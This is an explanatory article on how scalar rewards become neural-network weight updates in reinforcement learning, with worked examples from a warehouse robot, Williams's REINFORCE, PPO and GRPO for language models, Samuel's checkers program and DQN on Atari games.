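# Reward as a number: weighted sums, neural network weights and the limits of a single score

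## How a reward becomes a change in a network's weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, something outside it scores the result, and a training procedure uses the score to make well-scored behaviour more likely. The score is a single number called the reward (or reinforcement, in older papers). Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots this way. In most of these systems, the part that learns is a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called connection weights. Training changes the network by changing these weights, so a reward of 40 affects later behaviour only after some procedure turns it into small additions and subtractions, one for each weight.

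The word "weight" has a second meaning in this subject. Designers usually want several things from a machine. They score each one separately, multiply each score by a coefficient that sets how much it counts, and add up the results. Those coefficients are the reward weights. A person chooses them, typically before training starts, and there may be only three or four. The connection weights inside the network are set by the training procedure, which adjusts them repeatedly, and a large language model has billions of them.

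### A network with one unit

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by the weight on that connection, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result goes to other units or out of the network.

A hypothetical warehouse robot has a network with a single unit. At the start of each run, the robot must take either a fast route through a busy aisle or a slow route around it. The unit's two inputs are a backlog reading, which is 1 because parcels have piled up, and a crowding reading, which is 0.5 because the aisle is half full. The backlog weight is 0.8 and the crowding weight is −0.4, so the weighted sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns 0.6 into the unit's output, 0.646. This is the probability that the robot takes the fast route. A random draw decides each run, so with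 these readings the robot takes the fast route about 65 times in 100.

A policy is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in a given situation. Large networks have the same kind of policy but use far more arithmetic to compute the probabilities. A language model, for example, gives a probability to each fragment of text that could come next.

To improve a policy, the training procedure must determine whether to raise or lower each connection weight. One way is to change a weight slightly and measure the effect. Raising the backlog weight from 0.80 to 0.81 increases the probability of the fast route by 0.0023, a rate of 0.229 per unit of weight. The same change to the crowding weight has half the effect, a rate of 0.114, because the input it multiplies is only 0.5. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the connection weights. In practice, calculus gives the whole list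 at once, which matters when there are a billion entries. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its entry, and a small constant, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A learning rate that is too large can let one lucky run undo what the network learned from a hundred others, while one that is too small makes training very slow.

### Three wishes in one number

Suppose the robot's designer wants parcels delivered, quickly, without crashes. The robot earns 10 points per parcel, loses 1 per minute and loses 50 per collision:

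score = 10 × parcels − 1 × minutes − 50 × collisions

The reward weights 10, 1 and 50 are better read as exchange rates than as statements of importance. One collision cancels the reward for five parcels, and one parcel offsets ten minutes. Doubling all three reward weights would leave these rates and the ranking of any two runs unchanged. It would only double the size of each training step, which the designer could undo by halving the learning rate. Changing just one reward weight would alter the trade-off between that term and each of the others.

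Now compare two half-hour runs.

| Run | Parcels | Minutes | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 12 (+120) | 30 (−30) | 1 (−50) | 40 |
| Careful | 7 (+70) | 30 (−30) | 0 | 40 |

Most people who run warehouses would prefer one of these runs to the other, but both score 40, and nobody could tell them apart from the score alone. They tie because the penalty for a collision is 50 points. At 51 the careful run would score higher, and at 49 the reckless one would. A designer who chose 50 because it was a round number has unintentionally decided how many parcels make up for a crash.

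### From the run to the weight update

Follow the reckless run through training. The robot takes the fast route. Software counts 12 parcels, 30 minutes and 1 collision, which are the component scores, and the reward weights combine them into 40. From here on the counts play no part. The training procedure next subtracts a baseline, a reference level such as the average score of recent runs. If that average is 25, the difference is +15. This difference is the advantage, a measure of how much better the run went than usual, and it is the number that enters the weight update:

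change in a connection weight = learning rate × advantage × gradient entry

Ronald Williams published this rule and its derivation in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Its gradient entry is for the logarithm of the probability of the action the robot took, which means dividing the rates above by the probability itself. The division compensates for common actions receiving rewards more often. Here it gives 0.354 for the backlog weight and 0.177 for the crowding weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the backlog weight rises by 0.053 and the crowding weight by 0.027. In the same situation, the robot will now take the fast route with probability 0.66 instead of 0.65. If the recent average had been 55, the advantage would have been −15 and the probability would have dropped to 0.63.

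The procedure doesn't need a formula for how the warehouse works. Nobody could write down how changing a connection weight by 0.01 would alter the number of collisions, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it is enough to run the policy, observe the rewards and average over many attempts.

The careful run also scored 40, giving it the same advantage of +15, but the robot took the slow route. The update therefore makes the slow route more likely and cuts the probability of the fast one from 0.65 to 0.62. This step is larger than the one after the reckless run because the slow route is rarer and the rule divides by a smaller probability. Over many runs the two effects cancel exactly, with about 65 small steps toward the fast route for every 35 larger steps away from it. If the fast route always ends like the reckless run and the slow route always ends like the careful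 one, their equal scores exert no average pull on the connection weights in either direction, and chance decides where the policy drifts.

That cancellation also explains why subtracting a baseline is harmless. Without one, each run would multiply the gradient by the full 40. The backlog weight would rise by 0.14 after every fast run and fall by 0.26 after every slow one, with an average change of zero. With a baseline of 40, the average would still be zero, but the weight would not move at all. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that, in general, a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the variance, which is how widely single updates scatter around that average. One effective choice of baseline is a learned prediction of how well things will go from the present situation, which researchers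 call the value.

Real robots make hundreds of choices in a run, and the rewards can arrive along the way, such as 10 points at each delivery, −1 each minute and −50 at the moment of a crash. Training then aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the run, often with later rewards discounted. At a discount of 1% per minute, a parcel delivered half an hour from now counts for 7.4 points instead of 10. If the only reward is one total at the end, the procedure credits every choice in the run with that total. A run that beats the baseline makes all of its actions more probable, including a bad turn that caused a collision. The procedure can't identify that turn from a single run, but across thousands of runs, bad turns appear more often in low-scoring runs than in high-scoring ones, so the updates eventually make them less probable.

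### What the number leaves out

An ordinary neural network normally doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it is misleading to compare the reward to a biscuit given to a dog. The robot's unit receives a backlog reading and a crowding reading, while the reward of 40 appears only in the training software. The network doesn't store the reward either. After the update, the software can discard the 40, leaving a backlog weight that has changed from 0.800 to 0.853. Someone who inspected the new weight could not recover the score or tell whether one good run or several middling ones had changed it.

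The number also doesn't specify what the robot should have done. This is the main difference from supervised learning, the most familiar way to train a network, in which each training example comes with its correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the difference by the feedback given during training. Supervised learning provides the target output, while reinforcement learning provides only a reward after the action, and that reward may be delayed, sparse, noisy or incomplete. To train the warehouse robot by supervised learning, the designer would ask an experienced dispatcher to mark the right route for a few thousand situations. Each update would then raise the probability of the marked route, whichever route the network favoured. A score of 40 for the fast route doesn't show whether that route was the right one, because the slow route might have scored 10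 or 90.

Reinforcement learning and supervised learning nevertheless use similar arithmetic. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) observes that most reinforcement learning of language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the labels as the actions the learner took, weighted by how well they turned out. The resemblance is clearest when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure and there is no baseline. The model then trains on successful attempts as it would on correct examples, and failed attempts have no effect because they are multiplied by zero.

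Because the learner isn't given correct answers, it can only reinforce what it has tried. Suppose there is a third route, through the loading bay, that is better than the other two, and the network gives it a probability of one in a million. The scores for the fast and slow routes contain no information about it, so the robot may finish training without ever taking it. Training procedures therefore leave some randomness in the policy, even though some runs will predictably go badly as a result.

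### When a higher score is a better result

All of this assumes that a single number can stand for what the designer wants. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) attributes to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be well described as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a scalar reward, a single number rather than a list, can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly to them and disputes their preference for scalar rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the dogmas of reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means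 by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out the conditions on goals under which it holds, rather than affirming or refuting it.

The dispute matters less to someone building a robot than it might seem, because even a true reward hypothesis would mean only that a suitable reward exists, not that 10, 1 and 50 are the right coefficients. A designer who would give up fifty parcels to avoid one crash has a goal that a weighted sum can express, but these coefficients express a different goal, and the training procedure uses the coefficients as written. So the practical question about any system trained on a score is when a higher score means that the intended goal was met.

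In the warehouse example, the average reward could rise without the robot doing what its designer wanted. Suppose that with practice the robot still delivers 12 parcels in half an hour by the fast route, but now crashes in only half of those runs. The fast route's average score is then 120 − 30 − 25 = 65, against 40 for the careful route, so training will steadily make the fast route more probable and the average reward will rise. Before, the robot took the fast route 65% of the time and always crashed on it, so it crashed in 65 runs out of 100. As it comes to take the fast route nearly every time, that number will approach 50. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the designer wanted fewer crashes or none, but the score would be 65 in either case.

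## One random unit trained by reward: Williams's 1992 algorithm

The arithmetic that changed the warehouse robot's two connection weights is a special case of a rule for whole networks. Williams (1992) stated the rule in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved what it does on average and reported that it learns slowly. "Connectionist" was then a common word for work on neural networks.

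The simplest such network is a single logistic unit like the robot's, which outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For the robot, 1 means the fast route. The environment returns a reward that depends only on the unit's current input and output. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, and the next trial begins.

### Eligibility

In Williams's terms, the rule that updated the robot's weights is:

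change = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × eligibility

Eligibility is the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the output that the unit produced. In other words, it is the proportional change in that probability per unit of weight. For example, if a unit has p = 0.5 and an input of 1, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the probability of output 1 from 0.5 to 0.5025. This is a proportional rise of 0.005, and dividing it by 0.01 gives an eligibility of 0.5 after an output of 1.

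For a logistic unit the calculus comes out very simply. Write y for the output and x for the input on the connection. The log-probability changes with p at the rate (y − p) / p(1 − p), p changes with the weighted sum at the rate p(1 − p), and the weighted sum changes with the weight at the rate x. Multiplying the three rates cancels p(1 − p) and leaves

eligibility = (y − p) × x

The two gradient entries in the robot's update came from this formula. The less likely an output is, the larger its eligibility, which falls almost to zero for a near-certain output. A connection whose input was 0 had no influence on the draw, and its weight does not change.

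### Why the average update follows the gradient

The unit receives reward r₁ for output 1 and r₀ for output 0, so the expected reward is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀. Changing the connection weight changes how often each reward occurs, but not its size. We therefore only need to differentiate p, and the gradient is (r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p) × x.

The training procedure can't compute that directly, because each trial reveals only one of the two payoffs, but it can multiply the payoff it received by the eligibility. With probability p the result is r₁ × (1 − p) × x, and with probability 1 − p it is −r₀ × p × x. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is (r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p) × x, which is the gradient.

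The same argument works for any number of outputs. The rate of change of a probability equals the probability times the rate of change of its logarithm. Random sampling already weights each output by its probability, so the algorithm doesn't have to multiply by it. The algorithm uses only the reward's value, so the reward can come from a source with no usable derivative, such as a crash counter, a pass-or-fail test or a person pressing a button.

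The baseline drops out of the average for a related reason. The probabilities of all the outputs always add up to 1, so if changing a weight makes some outputs more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total amount. The average eligibility is therefore zero, and it is still zero when multiplied by the baseline.

Theorem 1 in Williams's paper extends this to networks with any number of random units. The average update never points downhill, because its inner product with the gradient of expected reward is zero or positive. If every learning rate is positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If all the weights also share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient.

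The theorem requires the baseline to be independent of the output just drawn, given the weights and the unit's current input. A baseline equal to the reward just received would violate this and make every update zero. The learning rate must not be negative, and it may depend only on the unit's own weights and on time. The output probabilities must be differentiable in the weights. Inputs and rewards must come from distributions that don't change over time, with each input independent of earlier ones. The theorem concerns the average update over all possible draws at one setting of the weights, so it doesn't limit how far a single update may differ from that average or determine where training will end up.

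### Adding ten points to everything

In this example, the unit has one input of 1, a connection weight of 0 (so p = 0.5) and a learning rate of 0.1. It receives 1 point for output 1 and nothing for output 0.

| Payoffs for outputs 1 and 0 | Baseline | Update after output 1 | Update after output 0 | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 |
| 11 and 10 | 0 | +0.55 | −0.50 | +0.025 |
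| −9 and −10 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.50 | +0.025 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |

Adding 10 to both payoffs leaves the average update at 0.025, as the theorem requires, but single updates are now about twenty times larger and half of them go in the wrong direction. Their standard deviation is 0.525, or 21 times the average. Averaging over many trials reduces the scatter only with the square root of their number, so it takes 21 × 21 = 441 trials to make the scatter as small as the average update. The 441 is the variance divided by the squared average, a ratio that Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) call the noise scale in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the original payoffs, or 10.5 from the raised ones, makes every update exactly 0.025 and the noise scale zero.

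The noise can also change where training ends. With no baseline and rewards of 11 for output 1 and 10 for output 0, producing either output makes it more likely to recur, and the effect is only slightly stronger for the one with the higher reward. In about 22% of training runs, the unit's first three outputs are all 0, which lowers the probability of output 1 from 0.5 to 0.24. Williams describes this as a biased random walk with some chance of settling on the inferior output. Once the unit has almost settled, it rarely tries the alternative, and the eligibility of its usual output is close to zero. Any baseline between the two rewards prevents this, because every update then favors the better output. For example, with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0.9 gives updates of +0.005 and +0.045.

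Subtracting 10 has the opposite effect. Each output becomes less likely after the unit produces it, so the unit keeps switching between outputs. Two designers, one who awards points and one who deducts them, can therefore rank outcomes the same way and get the same average gradient, yet see quite different behaviour during training if neither uses a baseline.

In 1984, Richard Sutton studied running-average baselines like the one in the warehouse example, under the name reinforcement comparison. Williams reports that REINFORCE with such a baseline outperformed every other algorithm in Sutton's tests. Lecture slides from McGill University describe a textbook experiment in which a learner chooses among ten options whose payoffs average 4 instead of 0. The shift had no effect on the version with a baseline, because the baseline adapted at once to the new level.

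According to an exercise sheet from the University of Mannheim, the baseline that minimises variance is an average that weights each reward by its squared eligibility, rather than the plain average. For a unit at p = 0.9 with payoffs of 1 and 0, the plain average is 0.9 and the weighted average is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the plain average gives updates of 0.001 after output 1 and 0.081 after output 0, whereas the weighted average gives 0.009 both times. Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan that suggested only a slight improvement in speed, and the weighted average is harder to estimate.

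### Multiplying everything by ten

Scaling the rewards changes the average update. Under plain gradient ascent, each update is the learning rate times the gradient, so a smaller learning rate undoes the scaling, as it did for the robot's reward weights. Payoffs of 10 and 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 give an average update of 0.25, the same as payoffs of 1 and 0 with a learning rate of 1.

Most large networks are trained with an optimizer, a procedure that converts gradients into weight changes, rather than by plain gradient ascent. A common optimizer is Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which keeps two running averages for every connection weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If all rewards are ten times larger, the first average grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold,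 so the square root of the second also grows tenfold and the weight change stays almost the same. It isn't exactly the same because Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If rewards jumped tenfold in the middle of training, the updates would be larger for several hundred steps with the default settings, because the average of squares adjusts slowly.

Adam doesn't remove the effect of a shift in the rewards. For the unit with payoffs of 11 and 10 and no baseline, the average gradient is only about a twentieth of its typical size, so Adam's steps would largely cancel one another and net progress would be about twenty times slower than with a good baseline. Adam also doesn't undo a change in a single reward weight. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same limit in forecasting models that learn from several data sources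 at once. Averaging over a batch of examples fixes how much each source counts before Adam acts, so Adam rescales the combined gradient without changing each source's share of it. When the loss depended on the scale of the data, the sources still converged in order of scale under Adam. Similarly, if a warehouse designer raises only the crash penalty from 50 to 500, crashes count for more relative to parcels, and no optimizer setting will restore the old balance.

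### One number for every connection

In a network made only of random units, every unit receives the same reward. The update for each connection uses that reward, the unit's output, its probability and the input on the connection, but no information about how the unit is wired to the rest of the network. A unit gets credit through the correlation between its output and the reward. If its 1s tend to coincide with high rewards, the weights that favour 1 will grow over many trials.

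This is an inefficient way to measure each unit's contribution. Suppose a network has 100 such units, each at p = 0.5, and the reward is the number of units that output 1. A single unit's choice changes the reward by 1 point, while the random choices of the other 99 typically move it by about 5. The updates for that unit are right on average, but most of their variation comes from the other units' choices.

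Williams showed how to do better when only the output units are random. The hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, then compute fixed functions of their inputs, and backpropagation can calculate how each hidden weight affected the probability of the output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in layered networks, applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, one layer at a time.

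Suppose a logistic hidden unit with an input of 1 produces 0.5 and passes it to the output unit through a connection weight of 3. The weighted sum is 1.5, so p = 0.818. If the output is 1, then y − p = 0.182, and the eligibility of the output weight is 0.182 × 0.5 = 0.091. The eligibility of the hidden weight is 0.182 × 3 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.137, where 3 is the connection weight, 0.25 is the hidden unit's slope and 1 is its input. Training multiplies both eligibilities by the learning rate and by the same difference, reward minus baseline. If that difference is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the output weight rises by 0.0046 and the hidden weight by 0.0068. If the difference is −0.5, the weights fall by those amounts instead.

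Backpropagation computes a separate eligibility for each connection, but only the reward, a single number, measures how good the output was. Language models have the same arrangement on a far larger scale. Their only random step is drawing the next token (a word or piece of a word), and backpropagation computes the eligibilities of the billions of weights that determine the token probabilities.

### One number for every step

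In many tasks, the network produces a series of outputs before any reward arrives. Williams gave an episodic version of the rule for these tasks. The training procedure adds up the eligibilities from all the steps and multiplies the total by the final reward minus the baseline. For the proof, Williams treated the network as if it were copied once for each time step, with every copy sharing the same weights. An episode then becomes one pass through a larger network, so the guarantee of Theorem 1 extends to episodes, which is Theorem 2. The software needs only one running total per connection weight, which it can update at each step before the reward arrives.

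Suppose the unit from the table produces 1, 1, 0, 1 in four steps, with its probability at 0.5 throughout. The eligibilities are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1. A final reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5 raises the weight by 0.05. If the third output alone had earned the reward, the weight should have fallen, but the sum counts all four steps equally.

When rewards arrive along the way, an output can't affect the ones that came before it. Williams noted that a potentially better method would take this into account instead of crediting every output with the whole total. A crash in minute 20 would then count against the robot's earlier choices but not its later ones.

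A baseline can also correct less when rewards are given at each step. Adding 10 points to each episode's total doesn't change the goal, but adding 10 points to every step rewards longer episodes if the learner can influence their length. The policy that earns the most may then never finish the task.

Longer episodes also bring more noise. Wei and colleagues prove that the variance of the basic estimator grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the final reward stays between 0 and 1 and the average squared eligibility at each step is bounded. They also measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks. As episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200, it rose from 13 to 533 for a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. The noise was considerable even though the method they used already subtracts a baseline.

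### Slow learning and critics

Williams acknowledged that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and that the episodic version was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times. He had no general theory of where the algorithm converges. In simulations it tended to stop at local optima, meaning policies that no small change could improve even though a better policy existed.

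Williams also found that the network tasks often needed a carefully chosen reward function, because some of the more obvious ones had severe false maxima. A designer could therefore choose a sensible-looking reward, follow its gradient correctly and still get stuck at one of these maxima. One variant that helped on certain tasks added a term for randomness, or entropy, to the reward, which rewarded the network for continuing to explore. That term is another component in a weighted sum, and someone has to choose its coefficient.

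The main way to reduce noise is to use a baseline that depends on the situation, because a robot's expected score is higher in an empty aisle than in a full one. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict this expected score. The policy is called the actor, and the two together form an actor-critic method.

A critic can also assign credit within an episode. Suppose a model is writing a mathematical proof, and the critic's predicted chance of success falls from 60% before a certain line to 20% after it. The training procedure can give that line an advantage of −0.4 without waiting for the end of the proof. Using a later prediction in place of the actual outcome is called bootstrapping. It removes much of the randomness from the remaining steps, but any error in the critic becomes an error in the update, and Theorem 1's guarantee about the average update no longer holds. Errors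 in a critic used only as a baseline add noise, whereas bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic can push the policy in the wrong direction, and collecting more data at the same weights won't correct that unless the critic improves.

### Why language models brought it back

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was for several years the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning. It is an actor-critic method that also limits how far each update can move the policy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of PPO's components were unnecessary for training on human preferences. PPO typically requires up to four models in memory: the one being trained, a frozen reference copy, a reward model that scores the answers, and a critic, which REINFORCE does not need.

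Ahmadian and colleagues argue that REINFORCE can work on a pretrained language model because the model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which makes large swings in the gradient less likely. Earlier studies, which found that REINFORCE failed on language because there are so many possible tokens, started from random or weak networks. The reward also arrives only when the answer is complete, so Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole answer as a single action. This resembles Williams's one-trial case, but with a vastly larger set of outputs.

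They tested this by varying how heavily PPO relied on its critic's intermediate predictions, which is called bootstrapping. Reward was highest with no bootstrapping and fell steadily as bootstrapping increased. PPO's limit on updates took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Across the models and datasets they tried, a basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer was preferred. These results are good evidence for tasks like chat and summarisation, where the episode ends after a single answer.

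A good baseline is also easy to obtain for language models, because software can give a model the same prompt as often as needed, whereas a warehouse can't restore the same parcels and crowds ten times. In the leave-one-out method that Ahmadian and colleagues tested, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to that prompt. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the first has a baseline of 0.37 and an advantage of +0.53, while the last has a baseline of 0.6 and an advantage of −0.4. Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps its baseline independent of that answer, as Theorem 1 requires.

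A close relative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the average of its whole group. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Developers cited lower memory use, simpler software and the unreliability of critics' predictions. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise describes a baseline computed from several answers to the same prompt as part of the dominant recipe for reasoning models. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues write that the reasons critic-free methods work as well as they do remain understudied.

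Critics are coming back into use for some tasks, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest why. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, varying the number of attempts per update. Averaging more attempts reduces noise but does not reduce a critic's bias, so a critic should help most when there are few attempts. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with 4 or 16 attempts per update. With 1,024 or more, GRPO tied or beat every version of PPO.

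For agents that type commands into a computer over dozens of turns, GRPO needed more attempts per update to catch up with PPO. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time, an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. These agent results rest on one training run per setting, so the exact crossover point could easily change. It is clearer that noise adds to the computing needed, because generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours and each attempt, however long, returned a single reward.

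## Checkers and Atari: learning to predict the score

REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Another family of methods trains a machine to predict how much reward each option will bring and to choose the one with the highest prediction. The reward changes the connection weights through the errors in those predictions. In an actor-critic method, the critic also learns to predict rewards, but a separate policy chooses the actions.

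### The coefficient that Samuel held fixed

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program for the IBM 704 computer. To choose a move, the program looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and scored the positions it could reach. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as mobility and control of the centre.

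Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a checkers program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features, but did not specify whether each feature was good or bad or how much it mattered.

Learning could change every coefficient except the one on piece advantage, which compares the two sides' pieces and counts a king as one and a half ordinary ones. Samuel fixed that coefficient because it was in effect one of the instructions defining the task. If its sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them. A player loses at checkers by having no legal move. The program tested for that separately, but it could rarely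 search far enough ahead to reach the end of a game, so piece advantage served as a stand-in for winning.

The program corrected its other coefficients by comparing two of its own scores. At each turn it subtracted the score it had given the board on its previous move from the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If the earlier score was 4 and the later one 7, delta was +3, so the earlier score had probably been too low. Features that had raised it deserved more weight, and features that had lowered it deserved less. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and it set the coefficients from these correlations rather than directly from each delta. It used 16 features at a time and replaced those with the weakest correlations with features from a reserve list of 22.

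The later score is usually the better guide because it draws on positions closer to the end of the game. But as Samuel pointed out in a footnote, a score that never changes would also make every delta zero, and the program could produce one by counting the squares on the board. Keeping piece advantage in the sum prevents this because captures change piece advantage, so the other features have to help predict captures.

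The coefficient on piece advantage in Samuel's sum therefore defines the goal, as the reward weights 10, 1 and 50 did for the warehouse robot, while the other coefficients estimate progress towards it. If the program puts too much weight on control of the centre, it will lose pieces it predicted it would keep, and delta will reveal the error. If Samuel had reversed the sign on piece advantage, delta would not have revealed the mistake, because the program could have predicted its losses perfectly while counting them as gains.

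The program practiced by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its coefficients as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its coefficients fixed during a game and adopted Alpha's after Alpha won. The learning was erratic at first. In the first 28 games, at least 20 features held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. After Samuel slowed some of the changes, Alpha won 18 games out of 28, drew 6 and lost 4, compared with 12 losses before. He cautioned that the figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating during some of the tests.

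A plain weighted sum also scores each feature separately, so it can't express that control of the centre matters only when the opponent has few kings. Samuel added some terms for pairs of features to get round this. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he judged a method based on tables to be much better than the weighted sum, although the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

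### A network that predicts points

A neural network can combine features in far more ways than a weighted sum can, and it can also learn the features. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a network trained at the London company DeepMind to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console. The network took in the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produced one number for each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions available in the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls going from pixels to a policy without hand-crafted features a major achievement.

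Each output predicts the return from taking the corresponding action now and the best actions afterwards. Researchers call this prediction an action value and write it as Q, so the training method is called Q-learning and the network a deep Q-network, or DQN. Most of the time, the program takes the action with the highest prediction. To keep it exploring, Mnih and colleagues made it act at random at first and reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames.

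Nobody can tell the training procedure what the right prediction was, because the rest of the game hasn't happened yet. It therefore builds a target from the reward that has just arrived and the network's own prediction for the next screen:

target = reward + discount × best next prediction

temporal-difference error = target − prediction

Suppose the network predicted 2 for moving left. The program moves left and receives a reward of 1, and on the next screen the highest of the network's predictions is 3. With a discount of 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The temporal-difference error is 3.97 − 2 = 1.97, so the prediction of 2 was too low. Each connection weight then moves in proportion to the error:

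change in a connection weight = learning rate × error × derivative of the prediction

The derivative is a connection weight's entry in the gradient of the prediction for moving left. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight with a derivative of 0.5 rises by 0.00985, and one with a derivative of −0.2 falls by 0.00394. Both changes raise the prediction from 2 towards 3.97.

This update resembles Williams's rule, with the error in place of the advantage. REINFORCE without a baseline makes an action more probable every time a reward of 1 follows it, whereas Q-learning uses the reward only to correct a prediction. Once the network predicts 3.97 in this situation, the same reward and the same next screen no longer change its weights.

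The error closely resembles Samuel's delta, since in both cases a later estimate corrects an earlier one. The reward in the target serves the same purpose as piece advantage in checkers. Without it, a network that predicted zero for every action on every screen would always have an error of zero, much like a checkers program that scored positions by counting the squares on the board.

Information about a reward spreads backwards through the game one step at a time. The first time the program eats a pellet in a maze game, the reward directly raises only the prediction for the last move before the pellet. The next time the program takes that route, the raised prediction becomes part of the target for the move before that, and so on. Once the predictions have settled, a reward of 1 adds 0.95 to a prediction made five steps earlier and 0.37 to one made a hundred steps earlier.

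The weakness of this method is that the target depends partly on the network's own predictions. Two consecutive screens look almost the same, so an update that raises the prediction for one tends to raise the prediction for the other. If the update above raised the prediction from 2 to 2.4 but also raised the best next prediction from 3 to 3.5, the target would become 4.465 and the error would grow to 2.065. Earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge in this way, with predictions that never settle.

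Mnih and colleagues reduced the risk by storing the most recent million frames of play and training on random batches of 32 experiences from this store, a technique called experience replay. Random sampling breaks up the runs of near-identical screens. It also weakens a feedback loop in which a program that currently favours moving left collects experience mainly from the left side of the screen. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) added a second copy of the network, which computes the targets and stays frozen between periodic updates. With a frozen copy, the target in the example would have stayed at 3.97. Neither technique comes with a proof that learning will converge, but learning never diverged in the 2013 experiments.

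The 2013 network played seven games, trained separately on each with the same learning settings. It averaged 168 points on Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player, and also beat the expert on Enduro and Pong. On Seaquest it averaged 1,705, against the expert's 28,010. The 2015 version played 49 games. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. Disabling the replay memory or the separate target network made the results worse.

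### Why every reward became 1, 0 or −1

Atari games award points on very different scales. Winning a rally in Pong is worth one point, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. If the reward in the worked example had been 1,600 instead of 1, the error would have been 1,600.97 and every connection weight would have moved about 813 times as far. A learning rate suited to Pong would therefore change the Ms. Pac-Man network's connection weights far too much, and lowering it enough for Ms. Pac-Man would leave a Pong network almost unchanged after each update.

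The problem is worse in the lower layers of a network, the ones nearer the input. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that a network trained to predict larger numbers grows larger connection weights in its last layer. Backpropagation multiplies the error by these weights, so doubling the targets, which doubles both, quadruples the updates to the lower layers. They trained a variant of DQN on 57 games with the original points and compared the typical gradient size across games. Even after they set aside the most extreme 5% of games, it varied by a factor of more than a million.

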